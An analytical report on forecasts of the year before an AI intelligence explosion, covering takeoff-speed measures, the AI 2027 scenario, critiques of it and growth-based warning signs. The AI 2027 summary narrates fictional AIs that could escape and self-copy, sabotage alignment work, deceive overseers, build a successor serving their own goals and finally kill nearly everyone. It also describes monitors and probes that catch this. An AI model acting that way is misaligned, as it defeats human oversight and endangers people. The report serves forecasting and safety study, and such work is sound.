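# The Year Before a Hypothesised AI Singularity: Pace of Progress, Control over Deployment and Warning Signs

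## What "the year before" means and how its pace is measured

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which progress driven by artificial intelligence becomes so fast that ordinary forecasting fails. Nobody knows whether it will happen. The usual argument for it builds on one by the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

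Good (1962) had sketched the idea three years before. He imagined engineers who first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times as much to reach that of a baby, and then only a little more to reach that of the baby Newton. They educate the machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought it more likely than not that this would happen within the twentieth century. It didn't, which is a reason to be wary of predicted dates but only weak evidence against his argument.

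Good's argument doesn't establish that progress would be explosive, because it has no rates in it. A machine that beats everyone at every intellectual task would also beat them at designing machines, but each successor might take longer to design than the last, and then progress would be steady or would stall. The argument also doesn't explain how the machine would know that its successor is better. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that an improvement loop needs some signal to replace human judgement, and that code and mathematics supply one, because a program can check the answer, but much of research does not. He compares a closed loop to a microphone held up to its own speaker. How much this matters depends on how much of AI research a machine can check for itself, which argument alone won't settle.

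### Three things people mean by "singularity"

The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity", which has since acquired too many meanings. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine, three of which matter here.

One meaning is mathematical, in which a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Suppose the speed of AI research doubles after two years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. Sandberg notes that few people, if any, think this would literally happen. He thinks such a model can still fit the growth that leads up to the date, and that the infinity is a hint that some other process will take over before then. People who dismiss the whole subject because infinite growth is impossible are therefore attacking a position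 almost nobody holds. Vinge explained in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) that he had borrowed the word "singularity" for a place where some regularity breaks down, and that nothing need become infinite there.

A second meaning is loss of predictability. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a point where "our models must be discarded", and reported that science fiction writers already felt an opaque wall across the future. The third meaning is the arrival of AI far beyond human ability, which Vinge considered the essence of the singularity. He combined the second and third meanings because he thought such AI would make the future unpredictable. But the third could occur without the second, since very capable AI could arrive slowly enough for people to predict what would come next.

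The confusion matters because people who use the word "singularity" can hold nearly opposite views. Yudkowsky (2007), an early writer on AI risk, sorted them into three schools: Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. The strong form of Accelerating Change holds that technology follows smooth curves, which makes the future fairly predictable. The Event Horizon school is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outsider can see nothing.

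Here, "singularity" means the point at which AI-driven progress moves too fast for ordinary forecasting. That point can't be measured directly, so this report ties it to an intelligence explosion, which is closer to measurable. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. "The year before" is the twelve months leading up to such an acceleration.

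People living through that year could not be certain of it, just as nobody in 1913 knew that it was the last year before a world war. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulates what happens after AI systems take over all of AI research. In some runs of its *AI Futures Model* (2025), AI reaches superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power is available. An observer at the start of either kind of run might see much the same thing. It is therefore more useful to ask what the last twelve months before an intelligence explosion would probably have looked like, if one does come.

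### How long the transition takes

"Takeoff" is the transition from AI with modest influence to AI far beyond human ability. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* lists his classes as fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries).

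The class matters a great deal for the final year. In a fast takeoff, nearly all of that year would pass as an ordinary year of research. Vinge's version of this, the "hard takeoff", might last under 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. In a slow takeoff no single year would stand out, and people could argue for decades about when the thing began. Only in Bostrom's middle class does the last year have a character of its own. (The labels are slippery, too. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines slow takeoff by how quickly world output doubles, and a takeoff that is slow by his test could be over within several years, which Bostrom would call moderate.)

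Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* separates the speed at which AI capabilities improve from the speed at which AI changes the world. For capabilities, he mainly measures the time from when AI could readily take over a fifth of all cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the needed adjustments within a year if they prioritised it. For effects on the world, he looks mainly at economic growth.

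AI capabilities could advance faster or slower than their effects on the world. Capabilities might advance quickly while regulation and safety worries keep AI out of most of the economy for decades. Or the same barriers might hold until a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, overcomes them all at once, so that the effects arrive faster than the capabilities did. Davidson thinks the effects are probably more important than the capabilities and harder to forecast. He also warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist.

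Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, proposes also measuring effects by how many years' worth of progress, at the old human pace, fields like batteries, robotics and spacecraft make in one calendar year. On a typical fast-takeoff view, AI improves itself to far beyond human level within months while physical technology barely speeds up, and then centuries' worth of inventions follow in months or less. On a typical slow-takeoff view, the self-improvement loop has to include automated factories and the rest of the physical supply chain for AI, so outsiders see machines changing the physical world before AI can do all of a scientist's thinking. She suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, with AI scientists speeding research up modestly or merely keeping it from slowing down. People who agree on when AI will automate science can therefore still have very different expectations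 for the following year.

### The feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems that then help more, would drive all this. Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, describe it as a loop. As AI systems get better and faster at AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces new AI systems, they enlarge the effective research workforce. The larger workforce then produces better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ now.

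Loops like this already exist. Better chips run better chip-design software, for example, and this has not led to explosive progress. On their account, the AI loop could differ by covering more of the work. As AI takes over more of the research, each advance speeds up a larger share of the next one. They name four frictions: good ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks resist automation, and some steps take time.

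The loop can run through software or hardware. A software advance is a better algorithm, better training data or better code, and a company can use the improved system almost at once. A hardware advance means more or better chips, which usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. An explosion through software alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed, is called a software intelligence explosion. This route matters most for the final year, because a chip factory begun at the start of the year would contribute little by the end. But a large training run can take three months or more, so a company that did them one after another would fit about four into the year. It might get around this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but how far that can go is unclear.

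### What people measure

Compute is the computing power that companies use to train AI systems, run them and test research ideas, for example by training two small models to see which method works better.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company doubles its training compute and its new algorithms need a third as much compute for the same result, its effective compute grows sixfold. This puts both sources of progress on a common scale, but the AI Futures Project points out that you need some way of measuring results before you can say that an algorithm reaches "the same result" with less compute. Partly for this reason, the group now shows its forecasts on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks.

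The pace multiplier is the current speed of capability progress divided by its speed in a stated earlier period. A company whose models gain in one year what used to take two has a multiplier of 2. Salvaggio reports that the evaluation group METR estimated roughly that figure for Anthropic in November 2026. More chips, more staff or a lucky discovery could also double the pace, so the multiplier doesn't measure how much of the speedup is due to AI.

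Forecasters also use multipliers that compare the speed of AI-assisted research with that of research by humans alone. The *Takeoff Forecast* behind *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a stage at which AI makes research 25 times as fast and the next milestone would take humans alone 19 years. If the speed stayed constant, reaching that milestone would take about nine months. But both figures rest mostly on judgement, and the forecast's 80% range for the 19-year figure runs from 2.3 to 380 years, which at the same speed means about five weeks to 15 years.

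Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers work with AI help than without it, and it is easy to confuse with the pace multiplier. If a researcher spends half her week coding and AI makes the coding five times as fast, she finishes a week's work in 60% of the time, an uplift of about 1.7. Even if coding became instantaneous, her uplift would only reach 2, unless she changed what she works on. Her laboratory as a whole speeds up by less than she does, because experiments still have to wait for compute. Thomas Kwa, in a note for METR (2026), guessed that researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive before research as a whole went twice as fast. Some of his colleagues disagree with the modelling behind that estimate, but there is little doubt that if engineers work five times as fast, AI progress speeds up by much less than that.

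Time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A system with a four-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert four hours, though the system itself may need only ten minutes. This is the most concrete of the measures, and many forecasters use its trend. However, the AI Futures Project concedes that nobody knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

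### Milestones on the way

Because the measures don't come with a finishing line, forecasters define milestones by what AI could replace. In the order in which they usually expect them:

1. An automated coder is an AI for which a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
2. A superhuman AI researcher passes the same test for research. The company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.
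3. A top-expert-dominating AI, in the words of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks".

Superintelligence lies beyond the third. The AI Futures Project defines it as the point where the AI's lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

A company whose AI writes nearly all of its code may still fall short of the first milestone if its engineers do the last few percent and that work is essential. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, estimates that the milestone corresponds to a roughly 20-fold speed-up in coding. The earlier *Timelines Forecast* for *AI 2027* used a stricter definition, which required an AI to do the coding work at 30 times the speed of the company's best engineer.

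Research taste, forecasters' term for the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from them, separates the first milestone from the second. The order of the milestones is a guess. In mid-2026 the AI Futures Project mentioned preliminary results in which a model matched human experts at research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers, although the group did not think that an automated coder existed yet. How many of the milestones would fall within the final year is also a guess, but all three could if takeoff is quick enough. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses "timelines" for the wait until one of the first two milestones and "takeoff" for the stretch from the second to superintelligence and beyond, so a forecast of one need not imply anything about the other.

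Scenarios, growth models, experiments and company records all bear on the final year. This report asks of each how fast capabilities would rise, who would decide what gets deployed and to whom, and what outsiders could see. The answers depend on one another. AI companies use their new systems internally first, and Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation of research could happen with no outside visibility. If so, outsiders could not measure a system until the people who control its release chose to release it.

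## Scenarios that narrate the final year

Some forecasters have written scenario forecasts of the year before a singularity, which are dated stories about how it might unfold. A probability forecast can give the odds of one event without describing what leads up to it, but the writer of a scenario has to decide what happens at every step. For example, if a company builds a dangerous system in January, the writer has to decide whether it tells the government, and that decision limits what the government can do in February.

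The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a single story that branches near the end. It runs from the clumsy AI agents of mid-2025 to superintelligence in December 2027. Starting from the present, the team wrote the first few months, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play the companies and governments involved, and collected comments from over 100 readers. Scott Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the text to make it engaging. The team built numerical models too, but used its model of takeoff mostly to check whether the story's pace was plausible. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read the scenario. CFG, a European think tank, builds several AI scenarios instead of one and asks outside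 experts to comment on its drafts.

*AI 2027* describes an early arrival by its authors' own estimates. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for the scenario's first big milestone. The most likely year can come well before the median when the possible dates cluster in the next few years and then trail off over decades. For example, 2027 might get 15% of the probability, more than any other year, while most of the probability still falls after it. The group's replacement model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding a further three to five years later.

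### From late 2026 to the leak

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows two invented companies, OpenBrain, an American company a few months ahead of its rivals, and DeepCent, its Chinese competitor. By June 2027 OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. This is clearly an intelligence explosion, so the preceding year starts around mid-2026, and its first half looks fairly normal from outside. OpenBrain releases a cheap version of its model Agent-1. The stock market rises 30% over 2026, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. Inside the company, Agent-1 speeds up algorithmic progress by 50% in early 2026, and by January 2027 its latest version can double the pace.

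In January OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace, but decides not to release it. The safety team has found that the model might be able to escape and copy itself onto other servers, and the company wants to use it for research. The only people who know what it can do are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen American officials, and many Chinese spies. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues call this ironic, because safety researchers had worried for years about AI that automates AI research inside a company, and OpenBrain now uses that danger as a reason not to inform the public.

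In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the US AI Safety Institute. The officials are most interested in its hacking ability. Someone mentions nationalising the company, but the President's advisers talk him out of it, and he settles for stricter security requirements. These come too late to stop Chinese intelligence from using an insider's login to steal the model's weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of. The thieves copy about 4% of the file from each of some 25 servers, slowly enough to avoid a spike in network traffic, and finish in less than two hours. An AI monitor detects the transfer, and the company's leaders tell the White House. The President puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage.

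Agent-3 arrives in March and fully automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best programmers working at 30 times human speed. Algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, because there are other bottlenecks and each extra coder helps less than the last.

By May the President and his advisers have seen an early version of Agent-3, but America's allies know nothing about it. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before deployment, but it counts only release outside the company as deployment. In June the multiplier reaches 10, and most of OpenBrain's researchers can no longer contribute anything useful.

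The public gets its first real look at these systems in July, when trailing American companies release models nearly as good as what OpenBrain had in January. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in all areas) and releasing Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper. Outside evaluators, who get the model a week before release, find that a retrained copy could help amateurs design bioweapons. OpenBrain releases the model anyway, relying on its resistance to misuse while it runs on the company's own servers.

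Between January and July, algorithmic progress runs at three to ten times its earlier pace, so those six months contain between a year and a half and five years of progress at the earlier pace. A forecaster who relied on released models would have a picture of the frontier that was only six months old but years out of date by that measure.

In AI 2027, AI is speeding up AI research 25-fold by August, and the White House grasps what is happening. Officials draw up contingency plans to seize the trailing companies' data centres, strike Chinese ones, and respond if an AI goes rogue. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is two months behind, with a 10-fold speedup. Agent-4 arrives in September. It is a better AI researcher than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about 50 times human thinking speed.

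### The vote

OpenBrain has the older Agent-3 test its successor, Agent-4. Agent-3 finds that Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks (work on giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) when random noise disrupts its internal workings, as would be expected if it had been spending effort on sabotage. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also give positive readings for deception and takeover. The company's human alignment researchers describe this inconclusive evidence in a memo, which a whistleblower leaks to the *New York Times* in October. The public then learns of Agent-4 for the first time.

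Until then the company has decided alone what to run internally and what to release. The President could have stopped it but didn't want to. Now the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives, which has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 and risk losing the lead to China.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals, and OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November. By December, senior politicians and generals are consulting it for hours a day. The public gets access to Agent-5 in mid-2028, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone.

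In the "slowdown" ending the vote is 6–4 the other way, so two people changing their minds make the whole difference. The AI Futures Project has the company cut the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, bring in several dozen outside researchers, catch the copies contradicting one another, and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by that point. The President then has most of the computing power of the five trailing American companies sold to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. Even so, DeepCent has caught up by December. (A 20-fold speed-up is still twice the pace of June, so "slowdown" is a relative term.)

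### Where the multipliers come from

The story's dates and speeds rely on a supplement to *AI 2027* that estimates how long each step would take. Its first milestone is the superhuman coder, the stricter, 30-times-faster version of the automated coder. This coder must also be cheap enough to run in large numbers. The supplement assumes that milestone is reached in March 2027 and forecasts the later milestones from that date.

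| Milestone | Date in the story (race ending) | Median forecast and 80% range | Speed-up of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | Assumed | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) | 250 |
| Superintelligence at every cognitive task | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) | 2,000 |

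These multipliers apply only to algorithmic progress. The scenario attributes about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more compute, which keeps growing at its usual rate. June's tenfold multiplier therefore makes overall AI progress only about five times as fast.

The figure of 5 is based on the assumption that coding becomes about 100 times as fast while experiments take as long as ever. The gains then have to come indirectly. A company can concentrate its compute on its most valuable project, since the team there no longer spends weeks writing code between experiments (1.5 to 3 times as fast). It can also design smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they waste a run (1.2 to 2), and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). The AI copies may share blind spots, which reduces the gain slightly. Multiplied together, these factors come to about 5.8, and the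 final estimate is 5.

The same method gave a speedup of 417 times for the superhuman AI researcher, which was judged too high, so the estimate relies on surveys instead. The first step is to imagine that everyone at the company works 30 times as fast. Each person then has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of work, which is estimated to cut progress per hour to 22% of normal, so research would go about 7 times as fast. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies this by 3, and making everyone as good as the best researcher multiplies it by 2.5. After a discount because the copies are too alike, the total is 26 times. A separate survey of five current or former employees of AI companies gave 24 times after some adjustments.

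The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks. The 22% comes from informal polls, one of which surveyed six safety researchers, and the 2.5 comes from eight of the authors' friends who work or used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If adding up separate gains overshoots by a factor of 16 for one milestone, the figure of 5 it produced for the previous milestone is also hard to trust.

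The estimates for the later steps are even less certain. The AI Futures Project estimates that humans alone would need 95 years to get from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence in everything, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million. With a range that wide, the project comes close to admitting that nobody knows. According to the project, a handful of outside forecasters supplied by FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected both of the earlier steps to take longer. They estimated about half a year from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher and another year to the superintelligent one, compared with the project's own estimate of about four months for each. On those figures, the superintelligent AI researcher that the story places in November 2027 would arrive in autumn 2028.

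### How the story has held up

*AI 2027* includes many numbers so that people can check its predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, checked some of them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They concluded in February 2026 that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July, with more data, they revised this to about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

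The pace varied widely between predictions. In mid-2025 the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation hit $500 billion about four months late. AI's contribution to research speed was behind, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. METR's time horizon was either on pace or a third too slow, depending on whether it is compared with the authors' model or with the curve they originally published, which contained an error. The headline figure also depends on the method of averaging, since Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories, but averaging over individual predictions would already have given 75% in February.

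Progress at 65% or 75% of the predicted pace is still a good result for a story that many readers took for science fiction, but the grading covers only the part that was easier to predict. Its authors consider the story much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, because until then they were mostly extrapolating existing trends. The final year depends on AI speeding up AI research, which the predictions about 2025 hardly test.

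In November 2026 the group got its first evidence on that part. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They inferred that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which they judged to be five months ahead of the story. This surprised them, because less than three months earlier even Kokotajlo, who had the most aggressive forecast, had a model that gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

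If the 75% rate held from April 2025 to November 2026, the graded measures would be nearly five months behind the story, whereas the November figure puts the world five months ahead. The two figures differ mostly because benchmark scores and revenue have built up over the whole period, while the November figure is a current speed. Progress can be behind the story's schedule overall and still be faster now than the story predicted.

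That doesn't explain everything, because AI's contribution to research speed was also behind the scenario in the February grading. Either the contribution grew very fast during 2026 or one of the estimates is wrong. The earlier estimate was the authors' own, and the later one rests on METR's assessment of a single company. METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, so the five-month lead could easily be much bigger or not exist. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had missed the jump but reached no firm conclusion. If the speed-up is real and lasts, the measures that lagged should start catching up with the scenario during 2027.

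### Critics and rival stories

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts most of METR's findings but thinks people are concluding too much from them. Faster AI research is evidence that AI can automate AI research, but it isn't evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at nearly everything. People who expect that step to take a long time usually think it depends on things outside AI research, such as data from other fields, and METR's report contains no evidence against that view.

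Tadepalli is right about that, and his objection applies to the story's weakest part. Agent-4 and its successor take about four months to get from research to everything else, which includes the step with the million-year range. He also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly because it has more compute for experiments. If so, AI's share of the speed-up is smaller than 1.7 and the story's five-month lead shrinks.

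Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes an earlier step. He compared the task lengths that *AI 2027* projected AI would complete at an 80% success rate with those it completed at that rate in real work inside OpenAI and Google. The projections were 111 times too long for OpenAI and 114 times too long for Google, and the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026.

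Part of the hundredfold error comes from comparing test tasks with real work. The scenario's curve is for METR's test tasks, with a separate allowance for how much messier real work is. Naam's figures suggest that this allowance needs to be large and that it isn't shrinking, which makes a superhuman coder in March 2027 less likely. The figures are weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up research when people break the work into short pieces for it.

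Other scenarios vary the competitors rather than the pace of progress. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors that enter 2027 only a month behind, which seemed closer to the actual industry in early 2026. Such a small lead would probably change control over deployment considerably. A committee that voted to slow down would lose its company's lead within weeks unless rivals slowed down too. But OpenBrain released Agent-3-mini only when competitors came close, so closer competitors might force companies to show the public their best systems sooner.

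### A story in which governments set the pace

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios, the plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open about what they have, and spread power across more companies and countries. Alexander calls it a wish list in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Kokotajlo discussed how the two governments could reach such an agreement, and what is most likely to happen if they don't, in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

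In Plan A, the pace of progress is a political decision. In *AI 2027*, capabilities rise about as fast as compute and ideas allow, and people react. If governments hold the pace down instead, a year with little visible progress would no longer suggest that the technology has hit a limit, and an observer would have to know what the companies could do as well as what they are doing. There might also be no recognisable final year, because progress that takes months in *AI 2027* would take years in Plan A.

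The dates in these scenarios will probably become outdated before anything else in them. Plan A gave 2030 as its default date in July, but four months later the same group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

### What a story is evidence of

Writing a scenario out in full tests whether its parts fit together. For example, if a company automates its own research in private, the public can debate this in good time only if the debate starts before there is much evidence or if someone leaks the information. This conflict is easy to miss until a writer puts both events on one timeline.

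A scenario also gives outsiders signs to watch for, even if they don't believe any of its dates. In *AI 2027*, these are mostly gaps between what the leading company has and what others can access or match. The company keeps its best model to itself for months, and an agreement to share models before deployment turns out not to cover internal use. Rivals release models in July that match what the leader had in January.

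Internal consistency is a weak test of a scenario, because many incompatible scenarios pass it. The two endings of *AI 2027* start from the same facts and are both reasonably consistent, but nearly everybody dies in one of them. Readers can't judge from the writing which ending is more likely. The tabletop exercises don't help with this either, because they show how players behave under the organisers' assumptions.

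A detailed story is unlikely to come true as a whole. If it depends on ten events, and each has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the whole story has a chance of about 11%. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland gave one specific guess about an AI's goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and said that any specific guess about them would be unlikely.

Readers tend to judge a scenario more likely when it has more detail, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. "Chinese spies steal the weights in February through 25 servers" is necessarily less probable than "someone steals the weights of a leading model", but it is easier to believe because it includes a motive and a method. The best protection is to check, for each detail, whether the outcome depends on it. Using 50 servers instead of 25 would not change the outcome, but if DeepCent were a year behind instead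 of two months, the main argument for continuing with Agent-4 would no longer hold.

Speed is the most important detail of this kind. In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything during 2027. *AI 2027* says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. Ten weeks would hardly leave time to brief the President, whereas five years would include at least one presidential election.

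## Economic growth as an early sign

If the transition to AI far beyond human ability takes years, economic growth figures might give early warning of it. Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that they would. It is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself, so somebody will build very powerful AI before anybody builds incredibly powerful AI. Very powerful AI would already be extremely valuable, so people would put it to use, and the economy would be growing at an unprecedented rate before incredibly powerful AI existed.

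The argument relies on the profit motive. He reasoned that if someone can raise a large sum to build an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was worth raising half as much to build one that could only transform the world, because it would earn enormous profits in those six months. Competition would then largely decide what gets deployed, since a company that held its system back would lose those profits to a competitor.

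Christiano called this a slow takeoff, which is a confusing name because AI changes the world sooner on this view. His test is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, whereas at the current rate of about 3% it takes more than 20 years.

### A worked example

Suppose that human output stays fixed at 100, that AI output triples every year, and that the two simply add up.

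| Year | AI output at year's end | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.2 | 101.2 | |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

In year 1, AI adds only 2.5 percentage points to economic growth, which an economist could put down to cheap oil or a good recovery. In year 4, total output grows by half, which nobody could miss, and in year 5 it doubles within a year for the first time. AI output triples in both year 1 and year 4, but it adds more to growth in year 4 because it has become a larger share of the economy.

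Over years 1 to 4, the total rises from 101.2 to 200, just short of doubling. But human output would grow too. If it grew by 3% a year, the total would rise about 2.1-fold over those four years and pass Christiano's test.

Tripling each year is close to the fastest growth in AI output that passes the test. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, total output would grow by about 1% one year, 11% the next, and 100% the year after that. The year of 11% growth would look like a very strong boom, but the year of 1% growth would not stand out.

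Christiano used the tripling model himself in his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. The post objected that AI might improve gradually and still barely affect the economy until just before transforming it, because its effect starts out so small. Christiano raised his odds of a fast takeoff, by his own test, from 30% to between 40% and 50%. Nearly all of that was for cases close to the boundary between slow and fast, and he gave less than 10% to a sudden leap.

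He expected several things to make growth more gradual than the model suggests. Humans and AI together produce more than the sum of what each could produce alone, so weak AI raises output earlier. Computers and factories take time to build, and doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the research.

However, growth figures could fail to show the start of an intelligence explosion driven by AI research, even if every AI system were for sale. Few people work on AI, so AI systems equal to a few million workers could speed up AI research a great deal if half of them worked on it. A few million more workers would have little effect on the growth of a world economy that already has billions.

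### Precedents

AI Impacts checked whether past growth would have passed a general form of the test: before world output doubles in a given number of years, it must already have doubled in no more than four times as many. Past growth almost always passed. The Industrial Revolution did too, so by this measure it was a slow takeoff.

There are two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, probably without having doubled in any earlier 24,000-year period. Records for that earlier time are so sparse that AI Impacts had to extrapolate, estimating that output would have taken about 45,000 years to double at the growth rate just before farming.

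This mildly supports Christiano's view, but less than "almost always" suggests. Most of the doublings in the record happened while growth was changing gradually, so they are weak evidence about what happens when something fundamentally new arrives. Farming and industry are the two obvious cases, and one of them probably failed the test. The estimates of prehistoric output are also very rough.

### Normal growth until the end

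Yudkowsky responded to the essay passage by passage, then discussed it with Christiano in an online chat in September 2021. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year "and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". If he is right, economic statistics for the final year would look like those for any other year.

One of Yudkowsky's reasons is that small technical differences can have enormous effects. Chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery of humans, but they have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. In a nuclear pile, the reaction dies out if each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, but keeps growing if the average is 1.001. Christiano had written that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the gap might be a month or an hour.

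Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be trying to make AI useful at every stage. Yudkowsky replied that a modest change to something like a chimpanzee still produced something vastly more general, so changes of that kind must exist. That is true, but it only shows that a jump is possible. Expecting one also requires a reason to think that developers won't find many profitable systems on the way, and companies have found quite a few since 2021.

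His other reason, which doesn't depend on a jump in ability, is regulation. Designing a vaccine already takes about a day, he said, and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that did it in an hour would save almost no time. Governments could already raise output enormously by opening borders and letting people build houses, but they don't. He expected them to make it illegal for AIs to build houses too. AI would then have little effect on output until it was powerful enough to get around the rules. Christiano thought adoption would speed up gradually, because AI between today's and the most powerful kind would take an intermediate time to deploy.

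Yudkowsky also expected prototypes to be far more advanced than anything on sale. If so, the people who could tell that the final year had begun would mostly work at the company that built the prototype.

### Output as a late measure

Kokotajlo made a more modest case in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He was concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Rising AI capabilities could cause both this loss and faster growth, but after different delays, and he saw no reason to expect the two to happen at the same time.

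He gave several reasons why growth might come second. Transforming the world economy means designing and testing products, building factories and displacing established firms, which could take years. Political and military takeovers can be quicker, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace them across the economy, but a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant AI adviser. And in a cold war, rival powers might keep their best AI off the market, so it wouldn't show up in sales.

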